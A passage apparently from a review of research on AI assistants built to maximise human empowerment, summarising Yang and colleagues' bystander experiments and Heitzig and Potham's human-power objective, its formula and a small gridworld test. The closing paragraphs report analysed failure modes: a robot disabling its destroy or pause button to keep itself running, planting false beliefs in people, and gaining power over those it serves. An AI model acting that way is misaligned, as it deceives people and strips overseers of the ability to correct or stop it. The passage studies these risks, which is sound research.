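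Designers can also change the assistant's objective to include the bystander. In the 106 layouts with keys where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained a new assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached theirs less often.

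Someone who pays for an assistant may not accept that loss. Giving the user more weight would reduce it, but Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

### Making human power the objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and give an AI system no other objective than human power. The system, which they call the robot, never tries to guess what people want. It considers a wide range of goals they might have and estimates how likely they would be to reach each one:

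power of h = log₂ [ Σ over h's possible goals of (probability that h can reach the goal)^ζ ]

The exponent ζ is above 1 so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

The probabilities allow for human error, so offering people more options doesn't always increase their power. If someone picks the option they want 88% of the time when there are two, and less often as the number grows, then by Heitzig and Potham's formula the robot should offer them about six. Offering twenty would give them hardly more power than offering two.

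To combine different people's power, the robot tries to minimize the sum of 1/X over all people, where X is the number inside the logarithm and works like a person's effective number of options. This protects those who have least. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking one option from the first person raises that person's term to 1, so the sum will be above 1 however many options the second person gains. If both have ten options, taking one from the first lowers the sum only if the second gains at least two. A further adjustment discourages the robot from reducing people's power now to give them more later.

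The robot also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. It can therefore increase their power by making commitments, such as labelling a button with what it will do when someone presses it. And it maximises "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This is a precaution against Goodhart's law, in case the measure leaves out something important.

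So far the idea has had only one small test. A robot and a human were on a grid, with a locked door between the human and part of it. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people. Heitzig and Potham also worked out how such a robot should behave in several simple situations. For example, if a human makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation twice before obeying a command.

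Their analysis also shows several ways the objective could go wrong. A robot that shares its research findings might become more powerful than the people it serves if it alone can understand some of those findings. It might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would lead them to a worse equilibrium. It might also let one person lose some power if others gained enough.

The robot also has a reason to protect itself, because people lose its help if it stops working. If it has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either, it will usually disable only the destroy button. It will leave both working only if it thinks people are very unlikely to use the destroy button. If it believes that it is very helpful, it may disable the pause button as well. These decisions depend on the robot's model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could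 make that model wrong in ways that suit the robot. A robot that overestimated how much it was helping would have more reason to disable the buttons, which would make the mistake harder for people to correct.
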